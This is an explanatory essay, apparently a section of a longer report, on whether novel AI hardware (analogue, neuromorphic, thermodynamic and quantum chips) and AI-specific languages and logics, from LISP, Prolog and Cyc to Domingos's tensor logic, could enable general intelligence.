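Finished models lose little performance at 4-bit precision. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of one model both scored 52.2% on a test of fixing real software bugs, while the score on a test of command-line work fell from 24.4% at 16-bit to 22.1% at 4-bit. Lower precision also speeds up training only modestly, by about 20% overall in *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), because the software still keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights.

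Developers are using less precise numbers in neural networks and putting the savings into larger models. If binary parts were too crude for these networks, one would expect developers to use more precise numbers instead.

### Analogue chips

An analogue in-memory chip stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny device, meaning how easily current flows through it. Applying a voltage V to a device with conductance G produces a current G × V, so the device multiplies the two values. Currents that meet in a wire add up. A grid of these devices can therefore multiply a table of weights by a list of inputs in one step, without moving the weights. Conductance can't be negative, so the chip represents a negative weight such as −0.7 with a pair of devices and subtracts one current from the other.

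In *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, IBM researchers ran a small language model on an analogue chip. Its 7.1 million weights used 28.3 million devices, and its accuracy on seven language tasks averaged 1.8% below the digital version's. This was the first analogue demonstration of a transformer of meaningful size, but Nemotron 3 Ultra has about 77,000 times as many weights. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* describes an earlier speech-recognition system with 45 million weights spread over several chips. Those chips had no digital cores, and some supporting calculations ran elsewhere.

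*Perovskite Neuromorphic Engine for Transformer Architectures* (2025) reports results close to those of a GPU workstation on object tracking and answering questions about images, with 1.7% of the energy. But a whole workstation is an easy baseline for a specialised device to beat, and a digital chip designed for the same network would also use less energy than the workstation.

Noise is the main obstacle for analogue hardware. Devices drift from their programmed values, and errors build up from layer to layer. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) reports that off-the-shelf LLMs perform worse on analogue hardware than 4-bit digital versions do. Rahman and Qian, in *Attention Under Attack*, found that a transformer is most sensitive to noise in the calculations that determine which pieces of text are relevant to each other. The most promising analogue designs are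 therefore partly digital. For example, Li (2026) keeps the analogue weights fixed and corrects them with small digital add-ons, with an overhead of about 4% per layer.

Space is also a problem for analogue chips, because they get their saving by keeping all the weights in place. A digital chip can load one layer's weights, use them, and replace them with the next layer's. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) describes a design with 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. At that density, 550 billion weights would cover a square about 34 cm on a side.

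### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips are modelled on the brain, and their artificial neurons stay idle until they receive input. A spiking neuron keeps a running total that slowly leaks away, and it sends out a pulse when the total passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2, the neuron keeps 90% of its total at each step, and it receives 0.9 each time. Its total goes from 0.9 to 1.71 to 2.44, when it fires and resets to zero. Neurons that receive nothing use very little power, and the memory sits next to the circuits that need it.

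The energy saving is clearest for signals that are mostly quiet. According to *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026), a vision chip called Speck uses between 0.7 and 15 milliwatts on typical tasks. Language models are harder because an ordinary transformer uses most of its numbers at every step. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) addresses this with a network that avoids multiplying large tables of numbers. The network had 370 million weights in 24 blocks, with one block on each chip. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* cites work of this kind as using up to 10 times less energy than edge GPUs, the small processors in devices such as robots, with 4 times the throughput. But the Loihi 2 paper bases its energy and speed estimates on a preliminary implementation, and edge GPUs are a different baseline from the large processors in data centres.

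That Loihi model used 1.58-bit weights, but Loihi 2 is a digital chip that stores its numbers in bits. Its advantage comes from where it keeps data and when it calculates.

A lack of software holds back every alternative. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) examined Huawei's Ascend processors. Although these are digital, commercially available and compatible with PyTorch, developers had to replace substantial parts of the standard software for serving LLMs, and the resulting version offered only some of the original's features. Software for a chip that computes with spikes or noise would need far more rewriting.

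### Thermodynamic chips

Digital chips spend energy on keeping random electrical fluctuations from turning a 0 into a 1. Thermodynamic computers put the fluctuations to work. Engineers build a circuit in which a table of numbers A sets how strongly the voltages resist being moved and pull on one another, let heat jostle it, and measure how the voltages vary. In suitable units, the average products of the voltages form the inverse of A. For example:

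A = [2 1; 1 2], A⁻¹ = [2/3 −1/3; −1/3 2/3]

The square of each voltage in this circuit would average 2/3, and the product of the two voltages would average −1/3. Nobody has to carry out the steps of the inversion, but the answer is an average over random readings, so making it ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many independent readings.

Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues built a thermodynamic computer from eight circuits on a board and used it to draw random samples and invert small matrices (*Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications*, 2023). Whitelam showed how to train this type of computer to do the work of a neural network, with much less energy "in principle" (*Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent*, 2026).

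The start-up Normal Computing has since made a chip, the CN101, in a project that the British funding agency ARIA (2026) supports. Tom's Hardware's *World's first thermodynamic computing chip reaches tape-out* gives a figure of up to 1,000 times better energy efficiency on suitable tasks. But Normal Computing described benchmarking as the next step when it announced the finished design, so the figure was a target rather than a measurement. *Spintronic Bayesian Hardware Driven by Stochastic Magnetic Domain Wall Dynamics* claims a ten-million-fold improvement for a magnetic device that generates random numbers. That score combines area, energy and speed, and if it multiplies them, a gain of about 215-fold in each would produce the claimed improvement. The image-recognition network that used the random numbers was a simulation.

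Such gains also apply to only part of the work. If random sampling takes a fifth of a system's energy, cutting that energy a thousandfold saves just under a fifth of the total. Digital chips can also use the method. *Hardware‐Native Gaussian Sampling With Probabilistic Ising Machines for Modern Communication Paradigms* reports large savings in sampling energy. Its design runs on a reprogrammable digital chip and uses pseudo-random numbers instead of heat as the source of randomness.

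### Quantum computers

Quantum computers have the strongest theoretical case for an enormous speed-up on some problems, but it is unclear whether AI problems are among them. In 2009, Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm that can solve certain systems of N linear equations in a number of steps that grows only with log N. The result attracted so much interest because neural networks also rely on linear algebra.

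Loading the data can cancel a quantum computer's advantage. Forty qubits have about 1.1 trillion amplitudes, enough in principle to hold the 550 billion weights of Nemotron 3 Ultra. But setting that many amplitudes to arbitrary values takes roughly one operation per weight, and reading the qubits yields only 40 bits. The 2009 algorithm assumes that the data are already loaded and that the user needs only a summary of the answer. In 2018 Ewin Tang showed that an ordinary computer with similarly convenient access to the data could come close to the quantum method in one promising application, recommending products to customers.

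Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm is more general. It finds one item among N in about √N steps, or roughly 800 steps for a million items. That speedup is too small to make blind search a practical way to find a program for general intelligence, because searching all 1,000-bit strings would still take about 10¹⁵⁰ steps. Gradient-based training already does far better than blind search.

Whitelam points out that quantum machines, like digital ones, need considerable energy to suppress thermal noise. In 2024, Google's Willow chip solved a specially chosen sampling problem faster than any known classical method could. That problem has no known use in training or running a language model, and the case for quantum AI still rests on theoretical step counts rather than on energy measured in a working system.

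### How much a large saving could change

The best argument for new hardware is that present chips use far more energy than the physical minimum. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit at room temperature must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In the figures Ma and colleagues use, one 16-bit multiplication takes about 3.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, roughly a hundred million times as much. A multiplication involves many bits, so the real gap is smaller, but still very wide. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows that general intelligence can run on little power.

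If a new chip cut a whole system's energy use a thousandfold, a computation that needs a gigawatt would need a megawatt. Developers could train far larger models, run them for much longer on each problem, or try a thousand designs with the energy that one takes now. A route to AGI that takes far too much energy today, perhaps a detailed simulation of a brain, might become practical. The hardware would then have made the difference without changing what is computable.

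This argument holds only if AGI is too expensive on digital chips, and nobody knows how much computation AGI takes. The saving must also persist at scale, even as digital chips improve. The analogue and neuromorphic results come from models thousands of times smaller than the largest digital ones, and the thermodynamic results come from even smaller circuits.

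## What happened to earlier languages and logics made for AI?

Researchers have designed special languages and logics for AI since the 1950s. They hoped to make intelligence easier to program by letting people write down knowledge and reasoning directly instead of spelling out every operation on numbers. These languages and logics couldn't expand what computers can compute.

### LISP

John McCarthy designed LISP in 1958. The main scientific language of the time, Fortran, was built for numerical calculation, while AI researchers wanted programs that could handle words, formulas and plans. LISP stores all of these as lists. It writes x² + 3x as

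(+ (* x x) (* 3 x))

where each pair of brackets contains an operation and the things it applies to. A program that differentiates formulas needs only a few rules. When a list starts with +, the program differentiates each part and adds the results. When a list starts with *, it applies the product rule. It keeps calling itself on smaller lists until it reaches x, whose derivative is 1, or a number, whose derivative is 0. Here it gets (1·x + x·1) + (0·x + 3·1), or 2x + 3. A LISP program is itself a list, so one program can write or modify another.

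LISP became the usual language of American AI research, and a team at Stanford University used it for DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer data. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls DENDRAL the first expert system, a program that applies a specialist's knowledge to a narrow subject. It searched through possible structures, using chemists' rules to narrow the search, and King says it performed at an expert level. The team had to get those rules from chemists because LISP contained no chemistry, and the finished program could do nothing outside that field.

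In the 1980s several companies sold computers built specially for LISP. Cheaper general-purpose workstations soon ran it well enough, and the market collapsed around 1987. Many features introduced in LISP outlasted those machines, such as automatically freeing unused memory, which Python also does.

### Prolog and the Fifth Generation project

A LISP programmer still has to describe how to reach an answer. Prolog was an attempt to leave that work to the computer. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) reports that Prolog's main creator, Alain Colmerauer, wanted people to be able to converse with machines. One of his earlier systems translated Canadian weather reports from English into French for many years. He next wanted to write a complete question-answering system in logic, and the first version of Prolog was ready in 1972.

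Like Datalog, Prolog is a language for logic programming. To answer a question, the computer looks for a rule whose conclusion matches the question, then treats the rule's conditions as new questions. When no rule matches, it returns to its last choice and tries another. The same rules can often answer several kinds of question. For example, two lines that define how to join lists can join [1, 2] to [3], and can also find all three ways to split [1, 2] into two lists, including those where one list is empty.

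In practice the programmer still has to think about how the search works. For example, a Prolog program might have a rule that parents are ancestors, followed by the ancestor rule from the Datalog example, which has its condition about ancestors before its condition about parents. If Alice is Bob's parent and Bob is Charlie's, Prolog correctly answers that Alice is an ancestor of Charlie. But when asked whether Charlie is an ancestor of Alice, Prolog first looks for anyone who has Charlie as an ancestor. Charlie has no children, so it tries the ancestor rule again, which leads to the same search, and the program never stops. Swapping the rule's two conditions prevents this, although the two versions mean the same thing in logic. Newer systems avoid the loop by keeping a table of the queries they have already encountered, as *Multi-paradigm Logic Programming in the ErgoAI System* (Kifer and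 Swift, 2026) explains.

Some searches take too long even with tables. If ten rules apply at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of twenty steps, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry nevertheless based a national project on logic programming. The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project began in 1982 and aimed to build large parallel computers for AI. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (Ueda, 2018) describes logic programming as the project's "central working hypothesis".

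McCarthy forecast the outcome well in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), from the SAILDART archive. He had little doubt that the engineers could build the parallel machines, but said that common sense would require fundamental discoveries, which nobody could schedule. When he visited the project's institute and asked who was working on common sense, he was told "no-one".

The engineers built the machines, and the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* lists five models, including one with 512 processors. But it was difficult to combine parallel processing with the way Prolog goes back to earlier choices. The project therefore moved to a language called KL1, in which the computer commits to the first rule that passes an opening test and never goes back to try another. Körner and colleagues point out that this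 gave up an essential part of what Prolog could do. Programmers who needed a search had to write it themselves.

The main Fifth Generation project ended in 1992, and follow-on work continued until 1995. A June 1992 New York Times story, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had missed many of its goals and that the government was offering the software to anyone who wanted it. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that the specialised machines had little commercial appeal. *ICOT Evaluation Report* (Tick, 1992) found that most foreign researchers praised the project's vision and saw the uncompetitive hardware as its main failure.

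Sources disagree about whether commercial success is a fair test. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, say the project's aim was always basic research for the international community, not industrial competitiveness, whereas Körner and colleagues say the ministry wanted to boost Japan's computer industry. For general intelligence, the answer to McCarthy's question matters more than sales. Faster machines could draw more conclusions per second, but they lacked the everyday knowledge to reason from.

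### Non-monotonic logic and the penguin

Everyday knowledge is hard to write in classical logic because most everyday rules have exceptions. Suppose a program contains the statements "all birds fly", "all penguins are birds" and "no penguin flies". When it is given the fact that Tweety is a bird, it infers that Tweety flies. When it is then given the fact that Tweety is a penguin, it infers that Tweety doesn't fly. The earlier conclusion remains because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that new premises never invalidate an old proof. The program now contains a contradiction, from which classical logic can prove any statement. One could change the first statement to "all birds except penguins fly", but ostriches, chicks and birds with broken wings don't fly either.

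Around 1980 McCarthy, Raymond Reiter and others developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can remove a conclusion. In one version, the program has three rules:

1. x flies if x is a bird and the program can't show that x is abnormal.
2. x is abnormal if x is a penguin.
3. x is a bird if x is a penguin.

Given only that Tweety is a bird, the program searches for a proof that Tweety is abnormal. It finds none, because it has no evidence that Tweety is a penguin, so it concludes that Tweety flies. Once someone adds that Tweety is a penguin, the second rule makes Tweety abnormal, the first rule no longer applies, and the program drops its conclusion without any contradiction. Adding ostriches as another exception takes one more line and no change to the first rule.

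This works well for one exception, but general rules can also conflict with each other. In a standard example, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally aren't, and Richard Nixon was both. The stable model approach gives two acceptable sets of conclusions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he isn't, while the well-founded semantics leaves the question undefined. ErgoAI, which Kifer and Swift develop, uses the well-founded semantics. This logic is weaker, but its running time grows only as a low power of the amount of data, while finding a stable model can take exponential time.

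Non-monotonic logic can also give answers that nobody intended. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott considered a story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. Their program used the general rule that things normally stay as they are. The logic allowed the expected outcome, in which the gun stays loaded and the man dies. It also allowed an outcome that even a child would reject, in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the man survives. Each outcome contains one exception to the rule, so counting exceptions doesn't favour either. Logicians found ways to rule out the second outcome.

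Kifer and Swift report that their system is now used for tax accounting, financial compliance and legal reasoning. In these fields, legislators and accountants have already written down the rules and many of the exceptions.

### Fuzzy logic

Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965 to deal with words such as "warm", which have no exact boundary. A fan controller might treat 20 °C as not warm at all, 30 °C as completely warm, and temperatures in between in proportion. Then 26 °C is warm to degree (26 − 20) / (30 − 20) = 0.6. On a similar scale from 40% to 80% humidity, 70% is humid to degree 0.75. Zadeh's "and" uses the smaller of the two degrees, so at 26 °C and 70% humidity the rule "if the room is warm and humid, run the fan fast" applies to degree 0.6.

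Another rule, "if the room is not warm, run the fan slowly", applies to degree 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If fast means 1,000 turns a minute and slow means 200, the controller can set the speed to the weighted average, 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 200 = 680. The speed changes smoothly with the weather, and an engineer can adjust it by editing ordinary-sounding rules. Hitachi used fuzzy control for the trains of the Sendai subway, which opened in 1987, and other Japanese companies used it in washing machines and cameras.

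A fan has only two inputs, and its designers know what they want it to do. With ten inputs and three labels for each, such as cold, mild and warm, a complete set would need 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules. Fuzzy degrees are also a poor substitute for probabilities. If "the coin will land heads" and "the coin will land tails" each get 0.5, Zadeh's "and" gives 0.5 for both happening at once, which is impossible. Fuzzy logic went beyond true and false decades ago, on ordinary binary chips, and turned out to be most useful for controlling machines.

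### Cyc

Douglas Lenat believed that AI programs failed outside their specialties because they lacked common sense. His example was a medical program that might diagnose a rusty car with measles. In 1984 he started Cyc at a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to the Fifth Generation project. The plan was to enter by hand the facts that everybody knows and encyclopedias leave out, such as that nobody can be in two places at once.

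Cyc's staff write this knowledge in a formal language and divide it into contexts, so "Dracula is a vampire" can be true in the context of fiction without contradicting "vampires don't exist" in another context. A general-purpose theorem prover was far too slow for so much material, so the developers added more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules. By 2017, after well over 1,000 person-years of work, Cyc contained roughly 1.5 million concepts and 25 million rules and facts. The project still exists, more than forty years after it began.

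Each entry requires decisions that people normally make without noticing. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) compares "the bottle contains wine" with "the wine contains alcohol". One can pour the wine out of the bottle but not the alcohol out of the wine, so a program that gives "contains" a single meaning will draw false conclusions. The paper attributes some past successes in this work to a few exceptionally gifted people, which suggests that hiring more staff would not have been enough.

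In 1995 Lenat asked whether applications would need Cyc or could manage with something simpler that lacked common sense. Chaudhri and colleagues think this question still hasn't been conclusively answered. But they acknowledge great progress in many of Cyc's intended uses, including translation, speech understanding and grammar checking, much of it due to neural networks and to knowledge graphs, which are databases of relations between things. This progress is strong evidence that such tasks don't need a hand-built store of common sense, but weaker evidence that such a store isn't useful, since Cyc was mostly closed to outsiders and its free version contained only a small fraction of its knowledge. Chaudhri and colleagues add that robot developers still build common-sense knowledge separately for every project.

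### Probabilistic programming languages

A probabilistic program contains random choices, and the computer works backwards from an observation to the choices that probably led to it. Suppose a program makes it rain with probability 0.2, turns on a sprinkler independently with probability 0.1, and makes the grass wet if either happens. The grass stays dry with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so it is wet with probability 0.28. Someone then reports wet grass:

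P(rain | wet) = 0.2 / 0.28 ≈ 0.71

If the program is also told that the sprinkler was on, the probability of rain falls back to 0.2, because the sprinkler already explains the wet grass. The program has withdrawn a conclusion, as in the penguin example, but it did so by lowering a probability and needed no special rule for exceptions.

Probabilistic programming languages let a scientist describe how the data arose and leave the calculation to general software. BUGS, from 1989, was an early example. ProbLog later added probabilities to Prolog, and Stan is now common in statistics. Many other languages followed, and Goertzel (2020), in *What Kind of Programming Language Best Suits Integrative AGI?*, considers most of them unnecessary.

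The calculation is often the bottleneck. With fifty yes-or-no choices instead of two, there are about 1.1 quadrillion combinations. The software can run the program many times and keep only the runs that match the observation. But if the observation has a probability of one in a million, getting a thousand useful runs will take about a billion attempts. Cleverer methods need far fewer attempts, though they can miss important possibilities. A person also has to write the model. It is fairly easy to learn from data that the probability of rain is 0.2, but much harder to discover that sprinklers exist.

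### Why none of them became general

Inference took a lot of computation in Prolog, Cyc and probabilistic programs because the number of combinations grew exponentially. A more restricted language can avoid some of this computation, as KL1 and ErgoAI do, but only by giving up some kinds of reasoning.

Entering knowledge by hand was expensive, even when it covered only one company's products. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to choose the parts for customers' computers. By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules, and around half of them changed every year.

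These systems also failed easily outside the subjects they were built for. King calls the difficulty of working out which knowledge is relevant the "Cabbages and Kings" problem, and says that science suits AI partly because a program studying one scientific problem doesn't need to know about vegetables or politics. A general system can't rely on a narrow subject to limit what it needs to know.

Weak support for learning made the other problems worse. Learning was difficult partly because a yes-or-no rule can't be changed slightly, as a network's weights can, since each condition is either in the rule or not. With 100 possible conditions, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, versions of a single rule, and no rate of change to use in choosing which one to try next. Researchers did find ways to search among them, and in the 1970s an extension of DENDRAL called Meta-DENDRAL learned rules from examples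 of mass spectra. But King says it remains unresolved how a machine can invent concepts that its designers never specified.

### Was the approach wrong, or only too early?

One interpretation of this history is that writing knowledge down by hand is the wrong way to build AI, because general methods that learn from data eventually overtake it. Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the best-known statement of this view. Another interpretation is that the ideas were sound but came before there was enough data and computing power, and before anyone could connect them to learning. Many researchers still expect symbols to matter. Chaudhri and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.8% of participants thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. No system with human-level reasoning exists yet to test this opinion.

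The success of neural networks at translation and speech supports Sutton's view, but the continued use of hand-built representation in other areas suggests that it isn't wrong everywhere. Banks and airlines depend on databases whose query languages are based on logic. An airline's booking system even uses a non-monotonic rule, treating any flight missing from its table as nonexistent. This is safe because the airline creates both the flights and the table. Proof assistants such as Lean check every step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules. They avoid much of the computation that inference requires because checking a proof is far easier than finding one.

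Automated solvers are the best evidence that some of the old ideas came too early. A solver takes a list of conditions and looks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies them all. In the 1990s researchers improved solvers by making them learn from dead ends. If making A and B both true leads to a contradiction, the solver adds the condition "not both A and B" and never tries that pair again. Modern solvers can handle many industrial problems with millions of variables, including checking chip designs, partly because of this learning and partly because computers are faster, though the worst cases still take exponential time.

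More computing power alone didn't make the more ambitious projects succeed. Computers have become thousands of times faster since the Fifth Generation project ended, and Cyc used them for decades without becoming generally intelligent. It is harder to rule out that the projects needed a connection to learning. King's robot scientist Adam, which he reported in 2009, expressed hypotheses about yeast genes in logic, chose and carried out experiments to distinguish between them, and revised their probabilities based on the results. It made new discoveries, but only about yeast, and it started from biological knowledge that people had supplied.

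## Which new languages and logics are proposed for AGI today?

Most current proposals belong to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Their designers want systems whose reasoning people can check, as in Prolog, and that learn from data by small corrections, as neural networks do. The boldest claims are for tensor logic, which Pedro Domingos published in October 2025. Ben Goertzel's MeTTa and Pei Wang's non-axiomatic logic grew out of older projects that aimed at general intelligence from the start.

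### Do fields take off when they find their language?

Domingos argues that "fields take off when they find their language." He writes that physics took off when Newton invented calculus, and couldn't have done so without it. His other examples include complex numbers in electrical engineering, Boolean logic in digital circuits and relational algebra in databases. A good notation saves time, makes important things obvious, and spares people from patching together a new solution to the same problem. He thinks AI still lacks such a language, which should hide everything that isn't AI, accept existing knowledge, reason and learn automatically, and scale without effort.

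A better notation could well speed up AI research, but Domingos's historical examples don't show that general AI is impossible, or even very far off, without one. He says Maxwell's equations would be unusable without Oliver Heaviside's vector notation. Yet Maxwell published his theory in 1865 as twenty equations in a much clumsier notation, and concluded from them that light is an electromagnetic wave. Heaviside's compact version came about twenty years later and made the theory far easier to teach and apply. AI has also advanced a long way in Python, the language that Domingos complains about.

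### How a rule becomes a multiplication

Tensor logic has only one kind of statement, the tensor equation. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, so a list has one index and a table has two. The toy network with weights 0.2, 1.9, −0.7 and 3 takes one line:

Y = step(W[i] X[i])

The index i appears only on the right, so the computer multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Mathematicians call this Einstein summation. With the inputs 0, 1, 1 and 0, the sum is again 1.2. The step function turns every positive number into 1 and everything else into 0, so Y is 1.

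Now take a Datalog rule from Domingos's paper:

Aunt(x, z) ← Sister(x, y), Parent(y, z)

It means that x is z's aunt if x is the sister of some y who is a parent of z. In tensor logic it becomes:

Aunt[x, z] = step(Sister[x, y] Parent[y, z])

This has the same form as the network. To see why it works, imagine that Tom and Sue are married and have a son, Leo. Tom also has a daughter, Mia, from an earlier marriage. Jane is Sue's sister. Mary is a half-sister of both Tom and Sue, because Tom's father married Sue's mother and they had Mary. If half-sisters count as sisters, two small tables hold the facts, with 1 for true, 0 for false, and a semicolon before each new row:

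Sister = [1 1; 0 1] (rows Mary and Jane, columns Tom and Sue)

Parent = [1 1; 1 0] (rows Tom and Sue, columns Leo and Mia)

For Mary and Leo, the computer goes through the possible parents and gets 1 × 1 for Tom and 1 × 1 for Sue, which add up to 2. For Jane and Mia it gets 0 × 1 for Tom and 1 × 0 for Sue, which add up to 0. The whole calculation is:

Sister × Parent = [2 1; 1 0]

step([2 1; 1 0]) = [1 1; 1 0]

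Mary is therefore an aunt of both children, and Jane is an aunt of Leo only. The 2 appears because Mary is related to Leo through both of his parents, and the step function reduces it to 1 because the rule depends only on whether a connection exists. Multiplying 0s and 1s is equivalent to "and", while adding the products and applying the step function is equivalent to "there is at least one". The correspondence therefore holds for Datalog rules in general.

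If we replace the 0s and 1s with decimals and the step with a smooth curve, the same equation describes a layer of a neural network, which training can adjust. The rate at which the sum for Mary and Leo changes with the entry Parent[Tom, Leo] is Sister[Mary, Tom], or 1. Tensor logic could therefore ease an old problem of symbolic AI, which is that a yes-or-no rule can't change slightly. Training would adjust decimal entries, and a threshold would then turn them back into facts or rules. The programmer still has to choose the pattern of the equation, but one pattern can cover many rules, such as those for aunts and uncles.

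Domingos shows in his slides that the notation also covers image-recognition networks, probabilistic models and an entire transformer, which takes about a dozen equations. Some symbolic programs need more work. For example, Prolog can build new structures such as lists while it runs, but in tensor logic the programmer would have to construct the matching procedure this requires. Plain Datalog programs always finish, but tensor logic programs may not, because the language can express recurrent networks and is therefore Turing-complete. Exact answers from probabilistic models can still take exponentially long to compute unless the program has a simple tree-like structure.

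### Reasoning with embeddings

The part of tensor logic that Domingos finds most interesting stores facts and rules as embeddings. In the simplest version, each object's embedding is a random vector of D numbers, scaled to length 1. The computer stores a set of objects by adding their embeddings together. To test whether an object is in the set, it multiplies the total by that object's embedding, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This calculation gives 1 for an embedding and itself, and 0 for two embeddings at right angles.

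Two dimensions are too few for this. Let Alice be (1, 0), Bob (0, 1) and Carol (0.6, 0.8). The set of Alice and Bob is (1, 1). The test correctly gives 1 for both Alice and Bob, but it gives 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 for Carol, who isn't in the set.

Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles. With 10,000 dimensions, two unrelated embeddings typically give a product of about 1/√10,000, or 0.01, which may be positive or negative. If the set contains 100 objects, these products partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. In general, for N stored objects and D dimensions, the standard deviation is √(N/D). Domingos sets the threshold at 0.5, which is five standard deviations from 0, so the test wrongly accepts an absent object about once in 3.5 million tries. With 1,000 dimensions, the standard deviation would be 0.32 and the test would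 wrongly accept about 6% of absent objects.

A relation such as Aunt needs a table of D × D numbers, one for each pair of dimensions. At 10,000 dimensions that is 100 million numbers, while a plain list of 100 aunts, each with one niece or nephew, contains 200 names. The full table takes more space, but a GPU can multiply full tables very fast. Domingos says the method is exponentially more efficient than working directly on tables that are mostly zeros, but he doesn't report any measurements. Rules can also run on embedded relations, but small errors then pass from one conclusion to the next, so he recommends regularly extracting the results, applying the threshold and embedding them again.

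Things change when the system learns its embeddings, because similar objects then get similar ones. Suppose the system has stored that robins fly, and the embeddings of robin and penguin have a product of 0.7. The question whether penguins fly will then get the answer 0.7. This kind of borrowing is helpful for a newly discovered songbird and harmful for a penguin. Domingos controls it with a temperature T, by passing each result x through the curve

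σ(x, T) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/T))

A high temperature is supposed to allow loose analogies, and a temperature of zero to leave only strict deduction.

### Would low temperature prevent hallucinations?

Domingos claims that this reasoning is "immune to hallucinations at sufficiently low temperature", unlike LLMs, which can make things up even at temperature zero. The formula needs a correction to achieve this. As T approaches zero, the curve turns into a step at x = 0, so the penguin's 0.7 becomes 1, and so would 0.05. The step has to be above the similarity between any two different objects. If it were at 0.5, the threshold for random embeddings, the system would still conclude that the penguin flies. At 0.9, only the robin itself would match. The reasoning would then be deductive, but the system could no longer infer anything about the new songbird from its similarity to the robin, and such analogies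 were a main reason for learning the embeddings.

Even perfect deduction is only as reliable as its facts and rules. If someone enters Jane as Tom's sister by mistake, the program will conclude that Jane is Mia's aunt, and every step of its reasoning will be correct. Missing facts can cause errors too. Tensor logic treats every unfilled entry as 0, so the program won't count a real aunt whom nobody entered.

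It is also unclear where the facts would come from. Tensor logic converts the sentence "Alice loves Bob" into a table in which position 0 holds "Alice", position 1 holds "loves" and position 2 holds "Bob". The table records where each word appears, but not yet the fact that Alice loves Bob. A simple rule could extract that fact, but a rule for "Alice loved Bob, or so her sister claims" would be much harder to write. An LLM could extract the facts instead, but its mistakes would then become the program's premises. A transformer written in tensor logic would hallucinate as much as the same transformer in PyTorch, because it would perform the same arithmetic.

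A program that reasons from a carefully checked database would still have an advantage over an LLM. Its users could look at every intermediate conclusion, trace a wrong answer to the false premise behind it, and correct that premise.

### The first tests

Domingos's paper contains no experiments. Shah and Zadrozny (2026), in *Implementing Tensor Logic*, carried out what they describe as its first empirical validation.

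Their first experiment computed ancestors in a family tree from the Bible with 1,972 people and 1,727 links from parent to child. The program started with the table of parents and repeatedly multiplied it by itself, one generation at a time, applying a step function after each round. After 74 rounds it had 33,945 pairs of ancestors and descendants and produced no new ones. The result contained every original link, nobody was their own ancestor, and Abraham's line back to Noah matched Genesis. This confirms an identity that one can also prove on paper. The run took 163 seconds. More than 99% of the table's roughly 3.9 million entries were still zero at the end, so a program that stores only the true facts could skip nearly all of that work.

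In the second experiment, Shah and Zadrozny trained embeddings on 490 facts that linked capitals to countries and countries to regions of the world. They then multiplied the two learned relations to find the regions of seven capitals. All seven answers were right, though the training data contained no direct link from a capital to a region. Random guessing among the six regions would get all seven right about once in 280,000 attempts, so the learned relations do combine. A database could answer the same questions with a two-step lookup.

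The third experiment used FB15k-237, a standard collection of general facts with 14,541 entities and 237 relations. The system has to fill in the missing part of a fact by ranking all the entities. A correct answer scores 1 if it is ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Tensor logic averaged 0.307. TransE, a simple method from 2013, gets about 0.29, and the best method that Shah and Zadrozny cite gets 0.478. They also removed 2,000 direct links from the training data and tested whether the system could recover 1,000 of them by combining two other relations. It averaged 0.335 and ranked the right answer first 24% of the time. But they gave the system the two relations, so it didn't have to work out which ones to combine.

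Shah and Zadrozny say they wanted to check the mathematics rather than compete for the best score. They haven't tested longer chains in embedding space, negation, or logics richer than Datalog. Their third experiment used the looser, learned kind of reasoning, so its many wrong answers don't refute the claim about low temperature, which remains untested.

### Is the idea new?

In 2026 Domingos submitted a revised version of the paper to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence, a journal that makes submissions public before reviewing them. An anonymous reviewer rated it "Bad" overall and found no new claims in it. The review lists more than twenty earlier systems and theories, and the reviewer seems to have had an AI compile the list.

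The most important item on the list, *TensorLog* (Cohen, 2016), supports the reviewer because it contains the central idea of tensor logic and appeared nine years earlier. It converts logical rules into products of tables, in a form that training can adjust. In one of its rules, Y is X's uncle if Y is the husband of X's aunt. The database records, each with a confidence of 0.9, that Eve is Joe's aunt and that Bob is Eve's husband. Multiplying the tables gives Bob a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 as Joe's uncle, which the system then compares with the weights of any other candidates. TensorLog covers only relations with one or two arguments, and it follows recursive rules only to a fixed depth.

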